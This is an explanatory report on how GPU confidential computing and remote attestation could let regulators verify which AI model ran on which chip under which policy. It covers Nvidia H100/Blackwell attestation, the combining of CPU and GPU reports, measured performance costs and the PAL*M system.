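# Demonstrations of AI governance using GPU confidential computing and remote attestation

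## What would an AI rule ask a chip to prove?

Confidential computing uses hardware features to keep data encrypted or isolated while a processor works on it, so that the people who run the machine cannot read it. Nvidia has built such a mode into its recent data-centre GPUs, the processors that train and run large AI models, and sells it to companies that want to use someone else's computers without exposing their data. The mode includes remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its identity and configuration and a distant party checks it. Researchers in AI governance also want to use this report, which might let a regulator, an auditor or a rival government confirm which AI model ran on a machine, and under what rules, without having to trust the machine's owner. Several groups have built prototypes and run pilots.

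A developer might tell a regulator that a certain server runs one approved AI model and nothing else, and an inspector would have to check this. The developer would not hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who had them would have the product. The inspector also could not read the users' conversations, because they are private.

That leaves the developer's own records, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that a log of calls to a model proves that the calls took place, not which weights produced the responses. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, mention providers who quietly serve a smaller model than the one they advertise, or the same model at lower numerical precision. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the regulatory approaches of the EU,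 the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on computing figures reported by developers themselves.

The developer's one sentence contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Which model ran. The weights that produced the answers are the approved ones, not a retrained or cut-down relative.
2. On which chip. The evidence comes from a genuine chip in the server under inspection, not from another machine or from software imitating one.
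3. Under which policy. Every request passed through whatever the rule demands, such as a safety filter, an age check or an audit log.
4. Whether anything else ran. No other work used the server on the side.

Others divide the problem similarly. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, asks whether a company's declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the policy, and whether the declarations are complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declared uses of computing from undeclared ones. Both treat unreported computing as a separate problem, which makes sense because a signed report can be strong evidence about the work it covers but contains nothing about a second job on the same machine or a chip in an undisclosed building.

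Baker and colleagues caution that even if an inspector establishes beyond doubt that a model scored below some threshold on a risk test, the threshold could still be the wrong one. Attestation can help only with checking compliance with the technical rule.

### Who has to convince whom

Five parties are involved. The chip owner bought the hardware, the cloud operator runs the machines day to day, and the model owner holds the weights. The chip maker designed the processor and vouches for the secret key inside it. The verifier, in this case the inspector, checks the evidence.

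These are roles, and one organisation may hold several. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on remote attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, allows any combination of roles and entities. A small AI company might rent GPUs from a cloud firm that leases them from an investor, which puts three organisations between the inspector and the chip. A large developer with its own data centre is chip owner, operator and model owner at once.

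The difference matters because confidential computing was developed for cases where those parties distrust each other, such as when a hospital does not trust the cloud firm with its patient records or a model owner fears that the operator will copy the weights. In these cases, somebody else in the arrangement has an interest in catching a dishonest operator. Once a single company or state holds all three roles, nobody on the inside has that interest, and the inspector has only the chip maker's certificates to rely on.

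### What the inspector checks

Most of the inspector's tools, including the cryptographic hash, are older than modern AI. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a very different string that starts with 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. The inspector can therefore keep the approved model's hash on file without having the model itself.

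A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Only the private key can make the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the message has changed.

Anyone can make a public key, so the inspector needs evidence that this one belongs to the chip. A certificate, which is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given thing, provides that evidence. The chip maker signs a certificate for the chip's public key, and the matching private key exists only inside the hardware. A higher key may certify the maker's signing key, and so on up to a root certificate that the inspector obtained beforehand. Without this certificate chain, as Gloria Z puts it, all anyone knows is that some key signed the hash. Whoever controls the maker's certifying keys could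 create convincing reports for chips that do not exist.

The part of the processor that produces the evidence is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can read the memory of each. With a TEE, the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but it can read only encrypted data. It can also still observe when and where the protected program reads and writes, which leaks some information.

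Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, and developers had to write software specially for them. A confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM, protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system, so ordinary programs run in it more or less unchanged. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both work this way. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the protection must also cover it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which all traffic between the CPU and GPU is encrypted, and the GPU provides a signed report in addition to the CPU's, using Nvidia's own procedure.

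As a confidential VM starts, the system takes measurements: it hashes each component before running it. The firmware comes first, then the program that loads the operating system, then the operating system's core. Each stage measures the next one before handing over control. The hardware folds the results into a register by a rule of this kind:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

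The rule lets later software add to the record but not erase earlier entries. A tampered operating system changes the register's value before it runs, and no instruction exists to undo that change. The reference value is the value that approved software should produce.

With these pieces, remote attestation is a short exchange:

1. The inspector sends the server a fresh random number, say 7319 (real ones are far longer). This is the nonce.
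2. The hardware puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with a key that the chip protects.
3. The inspector follows the certificate chain from that key up to the chip maker's root. If the chain breaks, the signature could have come from a laptop.
4. The inspector looks for 7319 in the report. If it is missing, someone may be replaying an old report from a day when the server was in order.
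5. The inspector compares the measurements with the reference values.

If everything matches, the inspector has good evidence that a genuine machine had loaded the approved software when it answered. The result can also trigger an action. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer sends out its AI model encrypted and releases the decryption key only to a device that has passed attestation.

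A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it works properly. If the approved program has a bug that skips the safety filter, the hash will still match. Someone still has to read the code and confirm that the program with that hash was built from it. A measurement of the operating system also doesn't automatically cover the model, a very large file that usually loads later.

### Why use a product built for someone else?

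Nobody designed GPU confidential computing for AI rules, and the first governance proposals mostly described more specialised mechanisms. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed firmware that would save and hash snapshots of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors could later examine the logs of a sample of chips. The following year Onni Aarne and colleagues suggested remote attestation from a secure module on the chip, and RAND researchers described a GPU that would drop to 1% of its performance without a licence. James Petrie and colleagues proposed the most specialised design, a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure that would watch all traffic to and from the AI chip.

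Mechanisms that need new hardware would take years to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. The total is at least five and a half years. Meanwhile, data centres are filling up with chips that lack the feature, which is why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls methods that work on existing chips especially valuable.

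Nvidia's confidential computing mode is already in that stock. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it is available on three generations of GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin) and doesn't require customers to change their code. Nvidia reports that models on Blackwell answer queries at up to 98% of their normal speed with the mode switched on. That figure is the seller's best case, but the method would still be practical with a much larger slowdown.

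Customers also pay for confidential computing, and Gloria Z bases the main argument for reusing it in AI governance on that demand. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have designed private AI services around confidential VMs to show users that the company itself cannot read their data. For users to believe this, the app on their phone has to check an attestation before it sends anything, and an auditor would run almost the same check. A treaty body could then add its own requirements to a system that companies maintain for commercial reasons, instead of pressing them to install one that earns them nothing.

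Market adoption is harder to judge. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, and the research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. Those figures cover all confidential computing, not just on GPUs. In the same survey, 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestations, the step that governance needs.

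Zero-knowledge proofs are the main alternative that needs no new chips. The provider attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it from a particular input, without revealing the model's weights. Checking a proof takes seconds at most and doesn't require trusting a chip maker, but producing one takes the provider much longer. Xia and colleagues cite one system that needs close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and another that takes about a thousand times as long to prove a single step of fine-tuning as to run it.

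That objection is getting weaker. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable published a rate of 53 tokens (word fragments) per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100. According to noze, the system limits the context to 16,000 tokens, although the model can otherwise take in 256,000, and rounds matrix multiplications to whole numbers. Attestable has not named the proof system it uses, so outsiders cannot examine how sound it is.

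But even a proof that took no time or computing power to produce would answer only part of the inspector's question. It would show which model produced an answer, and that a filter ran if the proof covered it, but not which chip did the work or what that chip did for the rest of the day. Attestation at least starts from a physical device, whereas a proof concerns a calculation that could have happened anywhere.

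AI governance that relies on commercial confidential computing inherits its threat model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes TEEs as designed to resist software attacks, such as those from a hostile hypervisor. An inspector may face an attacker who controls the building and can physically tamper with the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing components were designed to protect the user, who under an AI rule may be the one trying to cheat. Ansari accordingly rates remote attestation as "near-term" if it builds on today's commercial TEEs, but as "requires R&D" if it must withstand a state that has physical possession of the chips.

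## How does an Nvidia GPU prove what it is and how it is set up?

The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the first GPU with a confidential mode. Nvidia made the mode available to selected customers in July 2023, and later to anyone running a single GPU in a virtual machine. Nvidia described the design in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), but much of the firmware and software is closed. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed part of how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), which first circulated as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They added logging to the open parts of Nvidia's driver, recorded its traffic with an H100 and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

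### The key in the fuses

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on each H100, where nobody can change it. According to Nertney, the company keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. Outsiders cannot confirm that the copies are destroyed, and anyone with a surviving copy could sign reports for a GPU that was never in the server.

Nvidia also signs a certificate for the chip's public key. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates, which runs from Nvidia's root through the GPU model, the provisioning authority and the individual chip to a second key that signs the reports. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver supplies the other three. Since a tampered driver could supply a false root, the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy.

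### What happens at start-up

The host machine's operator turns on confidential mode, which takes effect after the GPU resets. During the reset, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall against the host. The GPU then boots in stages, as a few small security processors on the chip start one after another. They run firmware only if Nvidia has signed it.

This check, called secure boot, blocks firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. But an older version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, so the GPU also measures its firmware, much as a confidential VM measures its operating system. The measurement lets the verifier see which version is running.

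At every full reset, the GPU derives the attestation key that signs its reports from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The fused identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Gu and colleagues could not determine which on-chip processor handles attestation, because Nvidia engineers named one in a talk and Nvidia's patents name another. They argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

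### A private channel to the driver

The driver, the program an operating system uses to control the GPU, runs inside the confidential VM. When it loads, it opens an encrypted session with the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. The driver and GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden from anyone reading their messages. They then use that secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, with a total of 44 keys on an H100.

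Each channel also counts its messages and uses the count in the encryption. If the host records a message and resends it later, the counts no longer match and decryption fails. When the driver shuts down, the keys are lost, and the GPU will not open a new session until it has reset and wiped its memory.

### The challenge and the signed report

Once the session exists, the check follows the general pattern of remote attestation. On an H100 it goes like this:

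1. Software in the confidential VM generates a nonce of at least 128 bits and passes it to the GPU through the driver.
2. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record holds the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs all of this with its attestation key.
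3. The verifier checks the certificates, signature and nonce, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier reads the version numbers, downloads Nvidia's lists of reference values for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on the lists and compares them with the measurements.
5. If everything matches, software in the VM sets the GPU to "ready", and the GPU starts accepting work.

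The verifier can run these checks itself or send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which runs them and returns a signed result. Nertney presents the service as the main route and the local check as an option for sites without internet access. He warns that these sites may have outdated revocation data. He also describes a policy step at which the service can accept a report despite known mismatches. An inspector who relies on the signed result alone therefore also accepts Nvidia's policy.

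Checking a GPU's report locally still depends on Nvidia. Intel's own attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can verify GPU reports without sending them to NRAS, but its local verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia (Intel, 2026). A treaty body could keep its own archive of both, but Nvidia would still have written the reference values, and only Nvidia knows the full source code behind them.

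### Why the GPU needs the CPU's report as well

Intel describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE. The GPU only acts on requests from programs in the confidential VM, and the driver in that VM holds the session keys. An attacker who controls the driver can therefore read the data and choose what the GPU runs, even if the GPU's firmware is intact.

The GPU's report cannot reveal that the driver has been modified. The report covers the firmware that the driver loaded onto the GPU and identifies a driver version, but CENSUS found in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that it gives no guarantee about the driver itself. A modified driver could load genuine firmware and still obtain a flawless report. Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU's side, through measurements of the VM's operating system and files.

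The verifier therefore needs both reports and evidence that they come from the same server. Suppose an owner has two servers. Server A runs the approved software in a confidential VM but does no real work. Server B has a genuine H100 in confidential mode, driven by unapproved software. The owner forwards the verifier's nonce to both servers and returns the CPU report from A and the GPU report from B. Both signatures are valid and both reports are fresh, so a verifier who checks them separately will wrongly conclude that approved software is driving the H100.

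Using the same nonce for the CPU and GPU reports doesn't prove that they came from the same machine, because the owner can pass it to two machines. The approved software has to request the GPU report itself, over its own session with the GPU, and the inspector has to receive the result from that same software. The CPU's report can link the result to that software, because it has a 64-byte field that the VM can fill with anything, including the hash of a certificate.

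### The CENSUS study of Google Cloud

CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tried to build such a link in April 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100s. Intel's service was supposed to check CPU and GPU together, but the combined check did not work on Google's machines at the time. CENSUS chained the reports by hand instead:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the confidential VM.
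2. The program creates a new key pair and a certificate, and requests a CPU report that contains the nonce and the certificate's hash.
3. The client checks the CPU report, its measurements and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection to the program and confirms that the other end uses the same certificate.
5. Over that connection, the program confirms that confidential mode is on, that the GPU is not in its developer mode and that it is "ready". It then carries out the GPU attestation and returns Nvidia's signed result.
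6. The client checks the result and uploads its work over a connection to the same program.

This defeats the two-server trick if only the approved program could have obtained the certificate's private key and if that program collects GPU evidence honestly. The CPU's report does not include the GPU result. The program in the VM, not the client, chooses the GPU's nonce, so the freshness of the GPU report depends on software that the client can identify only by its hash.

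The core checks worked as expected, but CENSUS found several places where the client had to trust claims it could not check. Google provided a tool for reproducing the measurement of the VM's first-stage firmware, but not the firmware's source code. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs CPU reports and got the matching hash, but it had no comparable way to rebuild the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the VM. Intel can also derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could sign a falsified CPU report without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considered this unlikely. That assurance is probably enough for a commercial customer, but a rival government would have to decide how far it trusts an American company under pressure from the US government.

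The GPU's report does not include the "ready" state, so the client depends on the VM's software for that too. The VM crashed with a newer Nvidia driver than the deployment guide specified. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's attestation service and reported it to the company. CENSUS advised clients to compare the service's signed result with the original CPU report, since otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware.

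Combined CPU and GPU attestation has since become an ordinary product. By June 2026, Intel listed support for the H100 and the newer B200, on customers' own hardware and on some clouds. Intel checks the CPU report, forwards the GPU report to Nvidia and puts both results into one signed token. If Nvidia's service is down, the customer gets no token unless Intel's local verifier is in use. Intel's client collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately before combining it, so the verifier still has to confirm from the CPU measurements that an approved client and driver collected it.

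### What the report covers and what it leaves out

Intel publishes a sample attestation result for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. For each GPU, it lists the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, and whether the nonce, signatures, certificates and measurements passed their checks. It also shows that secure boot is on and debugging is off. The result has no separate entry for confidential mode, although *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes GPU attestation as confirming that a genuine Hopper GPU is running in that mode. CENSUS's program queried the mode separately.

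| Question | What the GPU's report contains |
|---|---|
| Is it a genuine Nvidia chip, and which one? | A certified key, the model and a unique identifier |
| Which firmware is it running? | Hashes and version numbers |
| How is it configured? | Measurements that cover security settings |
| Is the driver unaltered? | A version number, but no proof of the driver's integrity |
| Which program is using the GPU? | Nothing |
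| Which AI model is loaded? | Nothing |
| What has it done since start-up? | Nothing |
| Where is it? | Nothing |

People who buy the product run into the same limitation. A question on Nvidia's developer forum, *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, asks whether the report can identify the program or model running at a given moment. None of the entries in Intel's sample could do that. Identifying the model requires additional software in the confidential VM, along with evidence from the CPU side.

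The lack of a work history in the attestation report matters more to an inspector than to a customer. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, before the customer sends any secrets. A customer who controls the VM knows what it does next, but an inspector doesn't, and the report contains nothing about models loaded later. Repeating the check would show that the firmware was still in order, but not what work the GPU had done.

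Even approved software can allow changes after start-up. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the standard system for managing cloud software, may be able to open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential VM. Their system, EnclaveX, adds a module to the VM's operating system. The module hashes the AI application and requests its decryption keys only after the GPU has passed attestation. A separate service checks the hash before releasing the keys.

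Confidential mode also removes evidence that an inspector might want. GPUs have performance counters, which record how busy their parts are and help programmers find bottlenecks. Nvidia disables these counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal something about a customer's work. A developer mode turns them back on, but a verifier who cares about secrecy should reject a GPU in that mode.

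The unique identifier would let an inspector match a report to an inventory of known chips. The inspector still couldn't tell from the report whether the chip had been moved to another building, since a report can be sent over a network from anywhere.

### What is encrypted and what is only isolated

An H100 GPU cannot read a confidential VM's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a shared area of ordinary memory, called a staging or bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results return the same way. The host can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data, and the encryption method, AES-GCM, also detects tampering.

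The GPU computes on unencrypted data, and Nertney confirms that the H100's memory, which shares a package with the processor, also holds data unencrypted. Nvidia considers the package sufficient protection against common physical tools. A firewall protects this memory from software on the host. Gu and colleagues tested the part of the firewall that guards the GPU's control registers by reading the whole register area, about 4.2 million positions. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what they all mean.

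The encryption also has gaps. The driver encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor, but leaves much of the accompanying bookkeeping data unencrypted, including the markers that show which command comes next. Gu and colleagues warn that a malicious host could change those markers so that commands arrive out of order, twice or not at all. Some of this may matter less to a customer worried about secrecy than to an inspector, who needs the GPU to do exactly what the approved program asked. The researchers could not assess the most important path, which carries model weights and launches programs, because Nvidia keeps that part of its software closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

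Blackwell was expected to make staging buffers unnecessary. With Trusted I/O, the GPU would read the VM's private memory directly and hardware would encrypt the link. But Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for Nvidia's driver version 590 that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers. The B200 machine in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also used them, with a later driver. Linux received its first support for the new link encryption only in February 2026. Blackwell's clearest advance is that it encrypts the links between several GPUs. For a single GPU, data still moved in mid-2026 much as it did on Hopper. Nvidia's description of the evidence for Blackwell is also much the same as for Hopper.

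### What confidential mode costs on one GPU

Nertney's early white paper put the speed of the encrypted connection between CPU and GPU at about 4 gigabytes per second, but gave less information about modern language models. Later measurements of the slowdown range from almost none to more than a third. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models on H100s and measured a 4–8% loss in throughput (tokens produced per second). The loss shrank as they processed more requests together and used longer inputs.

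*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger penalty on a Google Cloud machine. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1% for one with 30 billion, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Schambach and colleagues recorded the largest overhead, on an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100.

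| Source | GPU | Model and conditions | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language-model inference | 4–8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% less throughput, 22% longer wait for the first token |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% less throughput, 28% longer wait for the first token |
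| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 128 tokens in and 128 out | 63% throughput overhead with one request at a time, 35% with 64 |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard software | 2–3% less throughput |
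| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 1 to 32 requests at a time | Under 1% less throughput |

The B200 results are the most informative because they include an explanation. Arithmetic on the GPU runs at normal speed, but each instruction from the CPU to start a piece of work takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, since it has to cross the encrypted channel. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the software issued about 185 such instructions for each round of tokens:

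185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

The time for a round rose from the normal 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8, so throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The remedy is to record the whole sequence of instructions and start it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the time for a round from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

The Qwen3-8B result has a different cause. After each round, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. Normally it starts the next round during the copy, but in confidential mode the standard software waited for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. A patch moved the copying to a separate worker, and the patched software ran Qwen2.5-72B at nearly normal speed under most loads, though it was still 6.5% slower in the worst of ten combinations of input and output length.

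The same B200 can therefore lose 39% or almost nothing, which suggests that software accounts for much of the spread in the table. The table does not show that Blackwell outperforms Hopper, because none of these studies ran the same model and software on both generations. Wang and colleagues also did not profile their system closely enough to say which operations took the time. Their virtual machine had secure boot switched off, so a careful verifier might have rejected the set-up they measured.

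Loading a model is slower in any case. The B200 machine moved data to the GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, depending on the test, compared with about 52 normally. A model with 72 billion parameters at 16-bit precision takes up 144 gigabytes, so loading it would take between 14 and 41 seconds instead of about three. The delay hardly matters for a service that runs one approved model for weeks, but it would matter for one that swaps models every few minutes.

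Nvidia's claim of up to 98% of normal speed comes from the better of these results. In Nvidia's 2026 test of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 server, with its software fixes applied, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load.

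## How can the proof name the model that ran?

The GPU's report doesn't mention the AI model, and the confidential VM's start-up measurement doesn't cover weights that load later from a disk the host controls. Software inside the VM therefore has to hash the weights as they arrive and tie that hash to something the CPU signs.

One way is to write the approved hashes into the software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose measured container image, a package of the program and its settings, lists the expected hashes of the model's files. These include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. A loader compares the downloaded files with the list before the model can start. The image also checks the GPU's attestation. A user who recognises the image's measurement therefore knows which model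 it accepts, without handling any GPU evidence. However, every new version of the model needs a new image, and the inspector needs a new reference value.

The alternative is approved software that can load any model but must report which one it loaded. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) outlines this for a company that publishes its server code but keeps its weights secret. The inspector reads the code, confirms from the CPU's report that this code is running, and can then rely on the hash the code computed from the weights. The hash can go into the 64-byte field that CENSUS used for a certificate. Since 64 bytes hold only two SHA-256 hashes, a program with more to report can hash the whole list, put that hash in the field and send the list separately.

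### The chain of evidence

For one answer from a chatbot, the evidence looks roughly like this:

CPU signature over [VM measurement, hash(GPU report, weights hash, input hash, output hash, nonce)]

| Link | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| VM measurement | An altered program or driver that reports a false hash |
| GPU report, collected by that program | An ordinary GPU, or one with unapproved firmware or settings |
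| Weights hash | A smaller, retrained or otherwise different model |
| Input hash | An answer to a different question, or to the same question with hidden additions |
| Output hash | An answer that someone changed after the model produced it |
| Nonce | An old report from a day when everything was in order |

Some of these links are weaker than others. The CPU itself establishes only the VM measurement. The rest comes from the program in the VM, and the CPU signs whatever that program puts in the field. If a bug makes the program hash one file and load another, the CPU will still produce a valid signature for a false claim.

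The inspector can check the chain without reading anyone's conversation, since the input and output appear only as hashes. But the inspector could still work out text that is easy to guess. If a user typed "yes", the inspector could hash a few likely words and see which one matched. Mixing a secret random value into the text before hashing prevents this.

A service may also pass each request through several models, for example one that answers and another that screens the answer. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) ties each output to the weights hash of the model that produced it, for every model in the pipeline. If the proof included only the main model's hash, an operator could replace the screening model undetected.

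### PAL\*M, a worked case

The most complete example is *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). An earlier system by some of the same researchers attested small classifiers that fitted inside an SGX enclave on a CPU. PAL\*M extends the idea to language models on a server with Intel TDX and one H100.

The scheme has four parties. The prover runs the server and wants to show something about a model. The initiator requests a piece of work and collects the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values from the fourth party, a trusted authority. Intel and Nvidia can supply those values for their own products, but someone else has to vouch for the hashes of models and datasets. Because the initiator collects the evidence, the verifier doesn't have to be online when the work happens.

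The host first starts a VM containing PAL\*M, and Intel's TDX module measures it. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The initiator sends the name of an operation, a challenge (such as a nonce) and the inputs. It can also point to files for the prover to download, or ask for a model that the prover owns.
2. The host saves everything to its disk.
3. PAL\*M copies the inputs into the VM's protected memory and hashes them there.
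4. It runs the operation on the CPU and GPU, and obtains the GPU's attestation.
5. It hashes the outputs.
6. It puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes into the CPU's report. A separate Intel enclave checks that nobody has altered the report, then signs it.
7. The initiator passes the signed report to the verifier, who checks the signature, the challenge, the VM, the GPU and finally the hashes.

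In step 3, PAL\*M hashes the copy it will use. If it hashed the file on disk and then loaded it, the host could swap the file in between.

When the verifier is absent, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend using a timestamp as the challenge for most operations. For inference they prefer a nonce, because a prover could otherwise run the same prompt many times and submit only the most favourable answer. The verifier could publish nonces that expire. It could also require evidence for whole chat sessions, which would make it harder to omit an unfavourable exchange.

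PAL\*M covers most of a model's life:

| Operation | What the signed report ties together |
|---|---|
| Training | Dataset, model architecture, settings, tokenizer, finished model |
| Fine-tuning | Original model, tokenizer, settings, new data, resulting model |
| Quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) | Original model, tokenizer, settings, resulting model |
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test data, score |
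| Inference | Prompt, model, tokenizer, answer, and for a session the chat history |

It can also attest to how someone prepared a dataset and to statistics about it, such as how often each word occurs.

Each report identifies its inputs and outputs by hash, so a verifier can link several reports. Suppose a regulator approved a model with hash A, and a company serves a fine-tuned version with hash B. A fine-tuning report shows that B came from A and a particular dataset, and an inference report shows that B produced a given answer. The regulator can then trace the answer to the approved model without seeing the weights of either model.

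### Hashing data that arrives in random order

A training dataset can be too large for the VM's protected memory, which was 128 GB in the prototype. Training software therefore often leaves the data on disk and reads records as it needs them, usually in random order. Because the host could change a record after the file is hashed but before the program reads it, PAL\*M has to hash each record as it arrives. But an ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records, so even a run on unaltered data would give a different result each time and match no reference value.

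PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count. The method turns each record *b* into a number h(*b*), multiplies all the numbers together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime *q*:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(*b*)^(M_b) mod *q*

Here M_b is the number of times *b* appears in the collection M. The program only has to store the running product, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result.

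For a toy example, take *q* = 101 and a dataset of three records. PAL\*M hashes each record together with its position in the dataset. Suppose this gives 7 for "cat" at position 1, 12 for "dog" at position 2 and 5 for "owl" at position 3. The reference value is:

7 × 12 × 5 = 420, which leaves a remainder of 16

A run that reads the records in the order 3, 1, 2 computes 5 × 7 × 12 and also gets 16.

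Now suppose the host cheats. When the program asks for record 1 it gets "owl", and when it asks for record 3 it gets "cat". If PAL\*M hashed only the words, the product would still be 420 and the verifier would notice nothing. The host could use such swaps to control the order in which the model sees its data, which can affect how the model turns out. But PAL\*M hashes "owl" with position 1 and "cat" with position 3, which might give 20 and 9:

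20 × 12 × 9 = 2,160, which leaves a remainder of 39

The mismatch shows that the dataset was swapped. With a prime as small as 101, a cheater could quickly find a false dataset that also gives 16. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a prime that large.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For programs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. The program can then check individual records against that final hash.

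The trusted authority may also have only an ordinary hash of the dataset. PAL\*M can compute both kinds of hash from the same copy and attest that they describe the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. At that rate the full collection would take more than nine hours, but the result would be valid for every later use of the data.

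### What the extra evidence costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. Their baseline already ran inside a confidential VM, so the figures below cover only PAL\*M's hashing and attestation and exclude any slowdown from confidential mode. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Operation | Baseline | With PAL\*M | Added time as share of total | Increase over baseline |
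|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 training, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| GPT-2 training, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B quantisation | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one prompt | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 66.4% | 198% |
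| Llama-3.1-8B, session of 50 prompts | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |

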